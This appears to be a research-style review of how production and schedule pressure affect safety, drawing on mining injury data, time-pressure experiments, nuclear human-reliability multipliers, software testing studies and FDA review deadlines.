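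In a similar sample from the same government records, workplaces averaged 7.75 recorded injuries and illnesses a year per 100 full-time workers. A 5–15% increase on that average would add about 0.4 to 1.2 cases a year for every 100 full-time workers. This is a larger difference than the mining study implies for a 20% price rise, but the evidence that pressure caused it is weaker.

This comparison can mislead because companies ended up in the group that just met the forecast partly through their own decisions and partly through luck, rather than by random assignment. Suppose a company receives an unexpected rush of orders. Its staff work longer hours, more of them get hurt, and the extra sales lift profits just up to the forecast. The company would fit the pattern even if no manager had considered the forecast. The comparison can also understate the effect of pressure, because a company that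 hurried its workers and still missed the forecast counts as a miss.

Two results make the pressure explanation more plausible. Injury rates were highest in companies that just met their forecasts, whereas general bad management would probably have produced the most injuries in companies that missed them. The higher rates in companies that just met their forecasts were also associated with heavier workloads and unusual cuts in discretionary spending, which includes training and oversight.

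Caskey and Ozel found a weaker relationship in highly unionised industries, where workers have more protection, in states where injury claims raise insurance premiums more, and among firms with a lot of government business, which a poor safety record can put at risk. If the pressure explanation is right, a company's response to a target depends on what it stands to lose by cutting safety.

### Do analysts make workplaces safer?

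Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, found fewer injuries at companies followed by more analysts, using data from 31,336 establishment-years. Moving from relatively few analysts (the 25th percentile) to many (the 75th) was associated with 16% fewer injuries, whereas one might expect more injuries if forecasts lead companies to neglect safety. The researchers suggest that analysts act as monitors, since they ask questions and notice problems that could later cost shareholders money.

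The 16% figure comes from a model that does not adjust for lasting differences between firms or industries. The researchers also tried several stricter models. The estimated effect varied more than fourfold across all the models but always had the same sign.

Bradley and colleagues also used a natural experiment. When a brokerage firm closes, or merges with another that already has an analyst covering the same company, the company can lose an analyst for reasons unrelated to its own safety record. They studied 16 such events and compared the affected workplaces with similar ones for three years before and after. Injury rates at the affected workplaces rose by an amount equal to 33% of the comparison group's average.

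The direction of the effect fits their explanation, but its size is hard to believe. These events usually remove one analyst, yet the estimated effect is twice the difference between companies with few analysts and companies with many. Either the simple comparison greatly understates the effect of losing an analyst, or the experiment overstates it.

In a University of Oregon dissertation, *Do Financial Analysts Influence Employee Treatment?*, Abdulsalam also used brokerage mergers but reached the opposite conclusion. Companies that lost analysts went on to treat their employees significantly better. Employee treatment covers more than injuries, so both results could be correct, but it would be unwise to treat either as settled.

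The finding about analysts is compatible with Caskey and Ozel's. Bradley and colleagues repeated the earlier comparison in their own data and again found more injuries in companies that met the forecast or beat it by no more than two cents. After they accounted for this, companies followed by more analysts still had fewer injuries. Having more analysts may improve safety most of the time, even if a forecast just within reach makes it worse for a while. This complicates the claim that outside pressure harms safety, because the people who apply the pressure may also be watching for its effects.

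### What safety costs a coal mine

The argument about production pressure depends on the assumption that safety slows production. If safer work were also faster, a manager who wanted more output would have no reason to cut corners. Researchers have tested this assumption in coal mines by studying what happens when accidents become more costly.

*Productivity, safety, and regulation in underground coal mining* (Gowrisankaran et al., 2015) examined what happened at coal mines after a disaster at another mine nearby. A mine has no control over such a disaster, but its managers and inspectors are likely to worry more about accidents afterwards. The study found that both accidents and productivity fell at these mines.

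*Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) reports a similar trade-off after a change in the law. In 2006 the United States introduced a category of "flagrant" safety violations at mines, with penalties of up to about $220,000 each. After a mine received one, its injuries fell by 20% and its miners' productivity by 6%. The lost production was worth 1.3 times the savings from fewer injuries.

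Inspectors are most likely to issue such a penalty when a mine's safety is unusually bad, so injuries might have fallen somewhat anyway. Even so, the drop in productivity suggests that the mines gave up some output to become safer. If coal prices rose, that lost output would be worth more, which is the mechanism Charles and colleagues proposed for metals.

### From routine injuries to disasters

There is good evidence that a stronger incentive to produce causes more routine injuries in US metal mining. The effect is modest, and part of it comes from longer hours and new workers. Financial targets plausibly do the same in other industries, but the evidence there is mostly correlational. None of these studies tested the effect of moving a deadline, so they are evidence about production pressure in general, not schedule pressure in particular.

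The effect on disasters is much harder to determine because they are too rare for this method. The data in the study by Charles and colleagues cover roughly 1.2 million worker-years. At the 2016 death rate for US mining as a whole, 10 per 100,000 workers, that would mean about 120 deaths. An increase of 2.8% would add three or four, while chance alone could easily change the total by ten. Disasters that kill many people at once are rarer still, so the study could miss even a fairly large effect on them.

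Pressure may increase disasters by a larger percentage than injuries. In Rasmussen's account, a large accident happens when several layers of protection fail together. Suppose there are four independent layers, and pressure makes each of them 10% more likely to fail. An injury that requires only one layer to fail becomes 10% more likely, but a disaster that requires all four to fail becomes 46% more likely (1.1⁴ ≈ 1.46). If the same pressure weakens all the layers at once, they are no longer independent, and the increase could be greater.

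It could also be smaller, because a company that would survive a broken arm but not an explosion has good reason to protect the checks that prevent explosions and save time elsewhere. Severe injuries rose less than injuries overall in the metal mines, although the problem with zeros makes that comparison unreliable. However, managers are often reminded of what ordinary injuries cost, while a weakened safeguard against a rare disaster may go unnoticed for years. The change in coal mines after a nearby disaster suggests that the mines had been running with less protection than their managers or inspectors wanted once the danger was fresh in their minds.

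## How much does time pressure raise human error in experiments?

In laboratory experiments, people under time pressure usually decide faster and make more mistakes. The increase in mistakes depends on the task and on how reliable people were to begin with. Engineers who assess hazardous plants often assume that a serious shortage of time makes an error about ten times as likely, but that figure is based in large part on expert judgement.

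These experiments have an advantage over the studies of metal prices and profit forecasts because the researchers control how much time people have. They mostly test one part of link 3, whether hurried people carry out a check badly, rather than whether they decide to skip it.

### The speed–accuracy trade-off

Faster decisions tend to contain more errors, a pattern psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. *The speed-accuracy tradeoff* (Heitz, 2014) reviews more than a century of research on it, including studies of ants, bumblebees, monkeys and people. In 1911, the psychologist Henmon asked people which of two lines was longer and found that their accuracy varied systematically with how long they took to answer.

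Most researchers now think that people gather noisy evidence bit by bit and answer once they have enough. Part of the mathematics comes from the statistician Abraham Wald. Heitz illustrates it with an inspector who must decide whether a batch of goods has too many defects to accept. Each item takes time to check, so the inspector wants to check only enough to keep the risk of a wrong verdict acceptably low.

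The drift-diffusion model applies this idea to a choice between two answers. Someone comparing two lines keeps a running total of evidence, which starts at zero. On average the total moves towards the right answer at a speed *v*, the drift, but random noise of size *s* also pushes it up and down. The person gives one answer when the total reaches +*a* and the other when it reaches −*a*. An error happens when noise carries the total to the wrong boundary first. (These boundaries are amounts of evidence and have nothing to do with the boundaries in Rasmussen's model.)

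Time pressure brings the boundaries closer together, so the person answers sooner and on less evidence. *Collective Decision-Making in Ideal Networks* (2014) gives the two formulas that describe the result:

error rate = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(2*av*/*s*²))

mean decision time = (*a* ÷ *v*) × tanh(*av*/*s*²)

The function tanh rises from 0 and levels off at 1. With *v* and *s* both set to 1, the formulas give these values:

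| Boundary (*a*) | Mean decision time | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.23 | 27% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 12% |
| 2 | 1.93 | 1.8% |
| 3 | 2.99 | 0.25% |

Halving the boundary from 1 to 0.5 cuts the mean decision time by about 70% and more than doubles the errors. Further down the table, extra time prevents fewer errors. Increasing the mean time from 0.76 to 1.93 units prevents ten errors per hundred decisions, while increasing it from 1.93 to 2.99 prevents fewer than two.

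Hurrying multiplies errors most for the most careful people, though. Someone who lowers the boundary from 3 to 2 saves about a third of the time and makes seven times as many errors, but still gets more than 98% of answers right. A claim such as "time pressure doubles errors" therefore means little without the starting error rate.

Some psychologists proposed a different explanation from the model's, that hurried people mix careful answers with pure guesses. According to Heitz, Swensson tested this by asking people which of two rectangles was longer and rewarding either speed or accuracy. People did mix in guesses when the difference was easy to see, but when it was hard to see, accuracy still varied with the time people took, even after Swensson set the guesses aside. Other researchers accept the model's boundaries but think that pressure also changes how strongly the brain responds to evidence.

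An inspector under time pressure could guess or look more briefly. Guessing skips the check, which is a safety shortcut by any definition. An inspector who looks more briefly has still done the check, and the records may look the same as if there had been no hurry.

Heitz also repeats Wayne Wickelgren's 1977 warning that error rates are hard to compare when people work at different speeds. A group that makes more mistakes than another may be less able, or it may have chosen to go faster.

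### What the pooled experiments show

Szalma, Hancock and Quinn (2008), in *A Meta-Analysis Of The Effect Of Time Pressure On Human Performance*, gathered 827 effect sizes from 125 publications. Overall, time pressure had a small harmful effect. On perceptual and cognitive tasks, it made people faster but less accurate. Because the overall figure combines speed and accuracy, it probably understates the loss of accuracy.

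In the few studies of physical movements, time pressure made people slower, and the results for accuracy were inconclusive. Results varied a great deal between studies on every measure, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job.

### Hurry and helping

Hurry can also make people ignore a problem outside their task. In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) studied 40 students at Princeton Theological Seminary. Each student prepared a short talk in one building and then walked to another to record it. An assistant told some that they were late, others that the next assistant was ready for them, and others that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned. The man was working with the researchers but did not know which message each student had been given.

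| What the assistant said | Students | Students who helped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few minutes to spare | 8 | 5 | 63% |
| Ready now | 22 | 10 | 45% |
| Already late | 10 | 1 | 10% |

The paper gives the percentages, and the numbers of students can be calculated from these and the groups' average scores. Indirect help, such as telling somebody about the man, counted as helping.

The difference is striking, but the two groups being compared had only 18 students between them, because a mistake in the random assignment put too many in the middle group. Chance alone would produce a gap this large about 4% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. If one more late student had stopped, the figure would be about 14%. The experiment is good evidence that hurry reduces helping, but it can't show by how much.

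Some of the students were going to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, and the rest on jobs for seminary graduates. In the first group, 53% helped, compared with 29% in the second. Darley and Batson found that this difference was not statistically significant, but with 19 students in one group and 21 in the other, they could easily have missed a real effect.

In interviews afterwards, almost all the hurried students remembered the man and, on reflection, thought he might have needed help. Some had not realized this as they passed, while others seemed to have decided not to stop and arrived looking anxious. Darley and Batson put this down to "conflict, rather than callousness", since the students were hurrying to help an experimenter who was depending on them.

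Both reactions could occur in a workplace. A technician who is late with one test may fail to register a strange reading on another instrument as a warning, or may recognise the warning but not act on it because colleagues are waiting. But the technician's job includes looking for faults, whereas nobody had asked the students to look out for strangers, so hurry may affect the technician less.

### How engineers put a number on time pressure

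Engineers who assess nuclear plants use human reliability methods to estimate how often operators will make mistakes, including in emergencies that have never happened. An analyst starts with a basic error probability for a type of task and multiplies it by factors for conditions such as poor training or a shortage of time.

One such method, SPAR-H, was the work of engineers who developed it for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Its basic probability is 1% for an error of diagnosis, such as misunderstanding an alarm, and 0.1% for an error of action, such as operating the wrong switch. Boring and Blackman (2007), in *The Origins of the SPAR-H Method's Performance Shaping Factor Multipliers*, traced the method's figures for time to an older handbook called THERP:

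| Time available in SPAR-H | Multiplier | Chance of a diagnosis error | Matching time in THERP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadequate | none (failure is certain) | 100% | 1 minute |
| Barely adequate | 10 | 10% | 20 minutes |
| Nominal | 1 | 1% | 30 minutes |
| Extra | 0.1 | 0.1% | 1 hour |
| Expansive | 0.01 | 0.01% | 1 day |

"Barely adequate" time is about two thirds of the average time that the diagnosis takes, so the tenfold increase comes from comparing 20 minutes with 30 minutes in a nuclear control room.

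In NUREG-1842, a review of reliability methods first released in draft in 2006, the NRC concluded that only a few of THERP's error probabilities had some empirical basis, and that even those had probably needed adapting to nuclear plants. The rest were judgements by people with decades of experience with industrial and military equipment, so they deserve some weight, but they are not experimental results.

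Laumann and Rasmussen (Martin, not Jens) noted in *Suggestions for improvements to the definitions of SPAR-H performance shaping factors* (2014) that the conversion to SPAR-H omits THERP's entry for a diagnosis within ten minutes, which has a 50% chance of error. They suggested a multiplier of 50 for extreme time pressure and 10 for high or moderate pressure.

They also pointed out that SPAR-H has a separate multiplier for stress, and that its definition of stress overlaps with time pressure. In one comparison, analysts' ratings of time and stress for diagnosis tasks correlated at 0.67. An analyst who counts the same time pressure twice might multiply by 10 for time and by 5 for extreme stress, raising a 1% chance of error to 50%.

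HEART, a British method that engineers also use in rail, health care and offshore work, has a similar figure. *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles* (Bell and Williams, 2016) reports that time pressure makes an error about 11 times as likely, and boredom about 1.4 times. Of the roughly 25,000 papers Bell and Williams went through to update the method, 180 met their criteria, which included at least ten participants per condition and usable error data. They left 32 of HEART's 38 multipliers unchanged, including the one for time pressure, because new evidence supported them or nothing new contradicted them.

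The two figures measure different things, so neither independently confirms the other. HEART's multiplier is an estimate of how much time pressure might raise error in the worst case, and an analyst applies only part of it when the pressure is milder. SPAR-H's multiplier applies in full to a crew that has two thirds of the time it needs.

The drift-diffusion model gives a rough comparison. If someone makes errors 1% of the time, moving the model's decision boundaries closer together until the mean decision time falls by a third raises the error rate to about 3.7%, whatever the drift and noise. That is a large increase, but much smaller than the tenfold increase in SPAR-H.

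People can also fail without hurrying, because time runs out before they finish. Suppose crews take 20 minutes on average to diagnose a fault, and their times follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 minutes. About 2% of crews would run out of time if they had 30 minutes, and about 16% if they had 25. A modest cut in the available time can therefore raise failures steeply when people have little to spare.

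The NRC has since compiled human-error data into 27 tables, two of them for assessing variation in the time tasks require. It also paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory to study ways to estimate the chance that a task takes longer than the time available. The project drew on structured interviews with experts.

### Does experience protect people?

Gideon and Boring (2024) argue in *Experience-Performance Impact Curve (EPIC)* that experience significantly changes how time pressure affects decisions, and that traditional reliability methods often neglect this. The drift-diffusion model shows one way experience could have this effect. Suppose an experienced worker picks up evidence twice as fast as a beginner, so that *v* is 2 instead of 1. With the boundary at 0.5, the experienced worker makes errors 12% of the time. The beginner needs a boundary of 1 to match that error rate, and takes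 four times as long.

THERP also gives lower estimates for experienced operators. According to Boring and Blackman, it estimates that heavy stress makes errors of action up to five times as likely for skilled operators and up to ten times as likely for novices. These estimates are for stress in general, not time pressure alone.

Experience helps most when the time goes into the worker's own thinking. If a material has to stay under load for three days to show whether it cracks, an expert has to wait as long as a beginner.

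### From seconds to weeks

In one experiment Heitz describes, people had between 200 and 700 milliseconds to identify a letter. A four-week project lasts more than three million times as long, which matters because people working over longer periods have more ways to respond when time is short.

A project team that loses a third of its schedule will not necessarily make ten times as many errors, or even twice as many. Somebody comparing two lines in an experiment can save time only by answering on less evidence, but a project team can drop a test that repeats another, borrow staff, work at weekends or ask for a later date. A colleague may also catch a mistake the following week. SPAR-H's multipliers don't justify predicting such an increase either, since they describe a crew responding to an emergency.

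Some of these responses add risks of their own, such as errors from lost sleep. Bell and Williams estimate that every 24 hours of lost sleep makes errors about 1.2 times as likely, so losing two nights would make them about 1.4 times as likely (1.2² = 1.44). If that estimate and HEART's figure for time pressure are even roughly right, a tired team that finishes its checks will make fewer errors than a rested one that badly rushes them. Over months, though, long hours can lead to burnout, which was associated with unsafe work in the workplace surveys.

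The experiments apply more directly to the many small judgements within a project. A reviewer with four hours to read 200 unusual test results has 72 seconds for each, and may well settle for less evidence or, much like the seminary students, fail to recognise a warning.

Running fewer trials also raises the chance of missing a fault, whether a trial takes a second or a day. If a fault appears in 1% of trials, a team that runs 300 trials has about a 5% chance of never seeing it, and a team that runs 100 has about a 37% chance. But a team that only has time for 100 trials on one machine could still run all 300 if it had three machines.

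A company can usually postpone a release, an option control-room operators don't have in an emergency. Laboratory experiments show what people do when the deadline is fixed, but not how often managers would move the deadline if testers asked. Experiments with software testers are more like project work, and field studies of software teams can also record what happened to the schedule.

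## Do tight schedules lead to software defects and skipped testing?

Tight schedules usually do lead to defects and skipped testing, though the evidence is weaker than you would expect from the number of studies. Software teams under time pressure tend to get more done per hour but leave more defects, and developers often say they cut reviews and tests when time runs short. Frequent releases don't have the same effect by themselves, because a team can keep each release small and still have enough time for it.

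### What the research finds overall

*Time pressure in software engineering* (Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues, 2020) reviews 102 papers, selected from 5,414 sources found by searching two databases and following up the citations in key papers. Only 12 of the 102 were experiments. The others included surveys, case studies, analyses of company records and computer models of software projects.

Kuutila and colleagues then counted the results of the experiments and company analyses that had measured actual outcomes. Nine papers found lower quality under time pressure, and three found the opposite. Seven found that people worked more efficiently, needing less time or effort for the same result. Two found pressure helped only up to a point, and two found it made people less efficient.

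The count for quality is less decisive than it looks. In two of the nine papers, chance could easily have produced the difference. Another measured clients' satisfaction, and another measured how often people's eyes settled on the information while they were choosing software to buy. All three opposing papers are also among the nine, because each reported results on both sides. The count omits a study by Hale, Hale and Smith, which is in the review's table and did not find more defects in projects with hurried schedules. Kuutila and colleagues add that researchers may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect.

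Two of the studies of company records show how large the effect might be. Cataldo found that the expected number of defects was 47% higher in projects with the most uneven workload from month to month than in those with the most even. Cataldo and Herbsleb studied 1,195 features of one large program and found that each additional week spent on a feature was associated with a 0.8% lower likelihood that it would fail when developers combined it with the rest of the program. Neither study measured pressure directly. A customer's late change to the requirements, for example, can make the workload uneven and also cause defects, even if the team has plenty of time.

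Most of the computer models assume that a compressed schedule increases the total work, whereas most of the measured results show people working more efficiently. Both could be right, because a team may finish sooner by skipping reviews and then spend months repairing the defects. A study that ends at release would not count that repair work.

### Why testers lose the most time

Testing comes near the end of a traditional software project. If design and programming each run two weeks late and the release date stays the same, the testers lose four weeks. Kuutila and colleagues suggest this as one reason time pressure appears most often in testing and other quality checks. Testers can therefore come under schedule pressure (link 2 of the causal chain) even if no competitor has brought the release date forward. Kuutila and colleagues conclude that the usual cause of time pressure is poor estimates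 of how long work will take.

In several studies in the review, developers described how time pressure affects their work. In a survey of 226 people by Ciolkowski, Laitenberger and Biffl, 75% named time pressure as an obstacle to reviewing software, making it the most common answer. Developers interviewed by Cao, Ramesh and Abdel-Hamid said they did less unit testing, which checks each small piece of code separately, when time was short. A study of 31 developers at four companies found that they avoided programming in pairs when a release was near, even though a second programmer can catch mistakes as the first one makes them.

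The effect of time pressure also depends on the type of work. At one telecommunications company, staff blamed time pressure for 40% of defects overall, but for 70% of faulty or inefficient algorithms and only 17% of missing or wrong functions.

These accounts are evidence that teams under schedule pressure skip checks altogether, rather than just doing them worse. But as in the workplace surveys, people who skipped a check may be using the schedule as an excuse.

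### Experiments with student testers

In *Time Pressure*, Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014) describe an experiment with 54 software engineering students at Aalto University in Finland. The students read the requirements for a cash machine in one session and for an online shop in another. They had to design tests for each system and list any defects in the requirements, such as a missing rule for what happens when the machine runs out of money. Most students worked once under time pressure and once without it.

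The researchers gave students in the pressed group more course credit for finishing sooner, rather than setting a deadline. Students who took 45 minutes kept the points they had earned for their work. Finishing in 5 minutes would have multiplied those points by 1.8, and taking 85 minutes multiplied them by 0.2.

| Average result | With time pressure | Without time pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 4.32 | 4.77 |
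| Test design score | 23.61 | 23.50 |
| Defects found per hour | 5.9 | 4.3 |
| Test design score per hour | 32.5 | 22.7 |

By these averages, the hurried students spent roughly 30% less time. Their tests scored just as well, and they found 9% fewer defects in the requirements. The 9% difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate loss.

In each group, students who spent longer found more defects. Mäntylä and colleagues concluded that hurried students missed defects because they spent less time looking, not because the pressure made them less capable. This distinction makes little practical difference to a company with a fixed release date, since a tight schedule also reduces the time for looking. The pressure was also mild, because the credit for the whole experiment was small and students could take longer if they thought the work needed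 it.

An earlier experiment by Mäntylä and Itkonen, with 130 students, used actual time limits. Students with less time found fewer defects each but more per hour. The researchers calculated that several hurried testers could find 71% more defects than unhurried testers for the same total effort, though the duplicates would have to be sorted out. Mäntylä and colleagues later acknowledged that the two groups had not worked under equal conditions, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But the idea is relevant to any company that can add testers when time is short.

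Time pressure seems to do more damage when a task has one right answer. When Topi, Valacich and Hoffer gave students less time to write database queries, the students produced fewer correct queries and did not work any more efficiently. Mäntylä and colleagues think time pressure suits tasks where quantity matters, such as finding as many defects as possible, better than tasks where a single mistake can ruin the result, such as programming an encryption algorithm.

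### Confirmation bias in testing

A tester can keep to the schedule and run every planned test but still choose tests that are unlikely to find defects. Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In software testing, it means checking that a program works instead of trying to break it.

*Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (Mohanani, Salman and colleagues, 2017) reports research linking confirmation bias in testing to more defects in software after its release. Suppose the specification of a hotel booking form says that guests enter an arrival date and a departure date. A tester with confirmation bias enters Monday and Thursday, sees a booking for three nights and moves on. Another tester thinks of cases the specification doesn't mention, and enters a departure before the arrival, leaves one date blank and books the same room from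 two computers at once.

Time pressure might strengthen this bias, because testers can copy ordinary cases from the specification but have to think up unusual ones. Salman (2019), in *The effects of confirmation bias and time pressure in software testing*, tested this with 42 students. One group had an hour to design tests for a music application, and the other had half an hour. Both groups showed clear confirmation bias, but it was not significantly stronger in the group with less time.

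The result changed when Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, repeated the experiment three times. All four sets of results combined showed that time pressure did increase confirmation bias. This is better evidence than the first experiment alone, but the effect differed between sites and the researchers could not find out why. Salman also interviewed 12 practitioners, and time pressure emerged as a major cause of the bias in their accounts.

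Hurried testers may not realise that their work has suffered. *Effect of time-pressure on perceived and actual performance in functional software testing* (Salman and Turhan, 2018) reports two experiments with 87 graduate students, which measured the share of possible test cases each student correctly identified. Time pressure significantly affected this share but not how well the students thought they had done, and Salman and Turhan concluded that testers overestimate their performance. The students in the experiment by Mäntylä and colleagues also rated their performance about the same with and without pressure. If professionals are similar, managers can't rely on testers' own assessments to learn that they had too little time.

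Giving the work to an AI model does not necessarily remove the bias. *A Vision for Debiasing Confirmation Bias in Software Testing via LLM* (2025) reports preliminary evidence that ChatGPT-4.0, now several generations old, also favoured tests that agreed with the specification.

### Austin's model of hidden shortcuts

Researchers in these experiments could see all the work that the students handed in, but developers in a company may take shortcuts that their manager cannot see. Robert Austin's model describes when they are likely to do so.

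INFORMS's *Turn Up the Schedule Pressure, Improve the Quality, Says O.R. Study* (2001) gives one of Austin's examples, in which a team installing software in a new factory fell behind. The developers met the deadline by taking a shortcut they knew would eventually crash the system, but only after their part in it was less obvious. The software failed a few months later, as they had expected, and the shutdown cost more than a late installation would have.

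In Austin's model, a developer who is running late can either miss the deadline, which everybody sees, or take a shortcut, which may never be traced to anyone. Missing the deadline does more harm to a career when few other people miss theirs. Managers often add extra time to the schedule so that fewer developers run late, but the few who still do have a stronger reason to take a shortcut, because missing the deadline would make them stand out more.

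In this example with invented numbers, a developer who takes a shortcut faces a penalty of 3 units, which covers a bad conscience and the risk of being caught. The penalty for missing the deadline is 10 units multiplied by the share of developers who can meet it without a shortcut.

| Developers who can meet the deadline honestly | Cost of being late | What late developers do | Developers who take a shortcut |
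|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 9 | Take a shortcut | 10% |
| 50% | 5 | Take a shortcut | 50% |
| 20% | 2 | Admit that they are late | 0% |

Comparing the middle row with the top one shows why extra time can help without solving the problem. The bottom row illustrates Austin's most surprising result, that managers can eliminate shortcuts by setting deadlines so tight that most people miss them and nobody thinks worse of those who do. Austin therefore advises managers to keep two dates for each task, a realistic one with extra time for planning and an ambitious one as a target for the developers.

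*The Effects of Time Pressure on Quality in Software Development* derives these results mathematically and does not test them on real teams. The remedy also looks fragile, because if developers who are running late start to hide shortcuts, most people will appear to meet even a very tight deadline, and being late will be embarrassing again. It also works only when missing a date has minor consequences, as may be true of an internal target. A company that has announced a launch to customers and investors cannot treat missing it as normal.

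The model still helps explain how pressure leads to shortcuts. The length of the schedule matters, and so does what happens to people who say they need more time.

### Is some pressure good for a project?

Many software researchers expect pressure to help up to a point and then do harm. If they are right, a graph of project length against pressure would be U-shaped, because projects would get shorter as pressure rose from a low level, then longer as mistakes and exhaustion set in.

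Nan and colleagues, whose formula for schedule pressure appears in the first section, reported such a curve in 2003 for both the length of projects and the work they took. They found no significant effect on quality. Kuutila and colleagues give these results less weight because the paper leaves out basic details such as the number of projects.

*Impact of Budget and Schedule Pressure on Software Development Cycle Time and Effort* (Nan and Harter, 2009) is a more careful study of projects at a large international technology company, 66 of them according to Kuutila and colleagues. Nan and Harter controlled for project size and complexity, software quality and how well developed the team's working methods were. They found a U-shaped curve for budget pressure but not for schedule pressure. Tighter schedules went with shorter projects and, less clearly, with less work. The study therefore does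 not support an ideal level of schedule pressure, although people might cite it for one.

It also provides little evidence about safety, because its outcomes were time and effort, and it used quality only as a control variable. Kuutila and colleagues interpret simple correlations in the data as showing that projects under more budget pressure had better quality and projects under more schedule pressure had worse quality, but these correlations do not account for other differences between the projects.

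### Short release cycles and compressed ones

The web browser Firefox provides a test of whether shorter release schedules lead to more defects, because its maker, Mozilla, switched in 2011 from releases about a year apart to one every six weeks. Khomh and colleagues (2012), in *Do Faster Releases Improve Software Quality?*, compared versions from before and after the switch and did not find significantly more bugs after release under the faster schedule. Mozilla also fixed bugs sooner, but the browser tended to crash earlier while people were using it.

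In separate research on Firefox, Mäntylä and colleagues found that after the change, Mozilla reduced the scope of its regression tests, which check that new code has not broken old features. It also hired contractors and relied less on its large community of volunteer testers, and testers did more of their work close to the deadline. Mozilla cut back a safeguard without a clear increase in bugs, which counts against assuming that a dropped test always lets a hazard through (link 4). But Firefox is one product, and a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the release schedule from the effects of other changes at Mozilla, such as hiring contractors.

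Frequent releases don't have to be rushed, because each contains fewer changes to test. Suppose a company releases a program once a year and needs ten weeks to test it. If it moves to eight releases a year, each has about an eighth of the changes. If testing time is proportional to the amount of change, each release needs one and a quarter weeks of testing, and the testers are under no more pressure than before.

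That changes if some tests take the same time however small the release is. Suppose one of the ten weeks is spent on fixed checks that testers must repeat for every release. Each small release then needs 2.125 weeks of testing, one for the fixed checks and 1.125 for the changes. If the company still allows only 1.25 weeks, the pressure on its testers is about 0.4 by the formula of Nan and colleagues. The company must allow more time, run the fixed checks faster or skip some of them.

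The number of weeks between releases therefore does not show whether testers had enough time, because that also depends on how much changed and how long the necessary tests take. The same is true of the intervals between new AI models.

Kuutila and colleagues think short cycles can even relieve pressure. Agile teams work in short cycles and test as they go, so a delay in one cycle need not use up the testing time for the whole project. But they also cite studies in which agile teams neglected testing.

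### Faster coding with AI

Google's research programme DORA surveys software professionals about how quickly they deliver changes and how often those changes cause failures. For years it has reported that the fastest teams also tend to have the most reliable releases. This is evidence against a fixed trade-off between speed and quality, but it isn't evidence that hurrying a team would make its software more reliable, since something else, such as good automated tests, could make a team both faster and more reliable.

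AI coding tools have complicated this pattern. In the June and July 2025 survey for Google's *2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025), 95% of respondents relied on AI and 30% had little or no trust in the code it generated. RedMonk (2025), an industry analyst, points out that AI use was associated with delivering more software, after being associated with delivering less a year earlier, but was still associated with less stable releases. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that this was no surprise, because there is always pressure to move faster and stability "kind of comes second".

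The survey can't show whether pressure is the cause, and these tools have improved a great deal since the summer of 2025. DORA published another report in May 2026, on the financial returns from AI. Its main message, according to DevOps Paradox's *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (2026), is that AI magnifies the problems of companies with weak reviews and unclear ways of working.

More recent data suggest that teams are adapting. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit, 2026) analysed more than 22 million automated runs from August 2026 that built and tested new code. It appeared in the newsletter of CircleCI, which sells systems for such runs. Early in the year, AI-generated code had been overwhelming many teams, and the success rate for the main version of their programs had fallen to a five-year low. By August the rate had recovered, even though teams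 were running more checks on each change. Most teams were still not delivering software any faster, because AI had sped up writing code more than people had sped up reviewing and checking it.

AI can thus put reviewers under pressure even when nobody has moved a deadline. If a company merges twice as many changes and its reviewers work the same hours, they have half as long for each one. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify responded to an increase of this size by reviewing its quality controls, changing how it tests and monitors software, and increasing its capacity to undo faulty changes.

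## Do deadlines weaken safety review before a product is released?

Drug regulators approve noticeably more drugs just before a deadline, and several studies have found that those drugs have more safety problems later. Researchers still disagree about whether hurry causes the problems, partly because serious problems are so rare that a few drugs can change the result.

Drug approval is closer to pre-release testing than mining or factory work is, because reviewers have to decide by a set date whether a product may reach the public. But they work for regulators and, unlike scientists racing to publish first, have no rival to beat. Their deadlines come from legislation or the calendar, so these studies can test links 2 to 4 of the causal chain but not link 1. The reviewers also don't run the trials. Companies usually spend five to ten years testing a drug on people before they apply, so a deadline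 shortens only the time for examining the results.

### The US review clock

Before 1992, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it was too slow. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies would pay fees, which the FDA could spend on more reviewers, and in return the FDA would work to deadlines. It had six months to review a "priority" drug, meaning one that improves significantly on existing treatments or has no satisfactory alternative, and twelve months for a standard drug. After 1997, the limit for standard drugs was ten months.

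The FDA had to finish nine out of ten reviews on time or risk losing tens of millions of dollars in fees. A review that had missed its deadline could no longer count towards this target, so the FDA had less reason to hurry it.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that approvals followed these incentives. Under the new law, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in month six as in month four. By month eight, its chance had fallen to about a twelfth of the month-six level. No such peak existed before 1992. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from month 12 to month 10, the peak moved too. This is strong evidence that deadlines affect when reviewers decide, but it doesn't show that they decide less carefully.

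### The dispute over later safety problems

In 2008, Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that drugs approved just before their deadlines had more safety problems afterwards. Researchers usually measure these problems by counting drugs that leave the market for safety reasons and drugs that receive a new boxed warning, which is displayed prominently on the label. The painkiller Vioxx, for example, was approved after 5.9 months, just before its six-month deadline, and came off the market in 2004.

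Three FDA officials, Nardinelli, Lanthier and Temple, challenged the finding in a letter to the same journal. The FDA also published its own data on 314 new drugs. Of the 88 approved in the last two months before a deadline, 5 later came off the market for safety reasons (5.7%), compared with 6 of the other 226 (2.7%). The deadline group also received new boxed warnings more often (11.4%, compared with 8.4% of the others). Neither difference was statistically significant.

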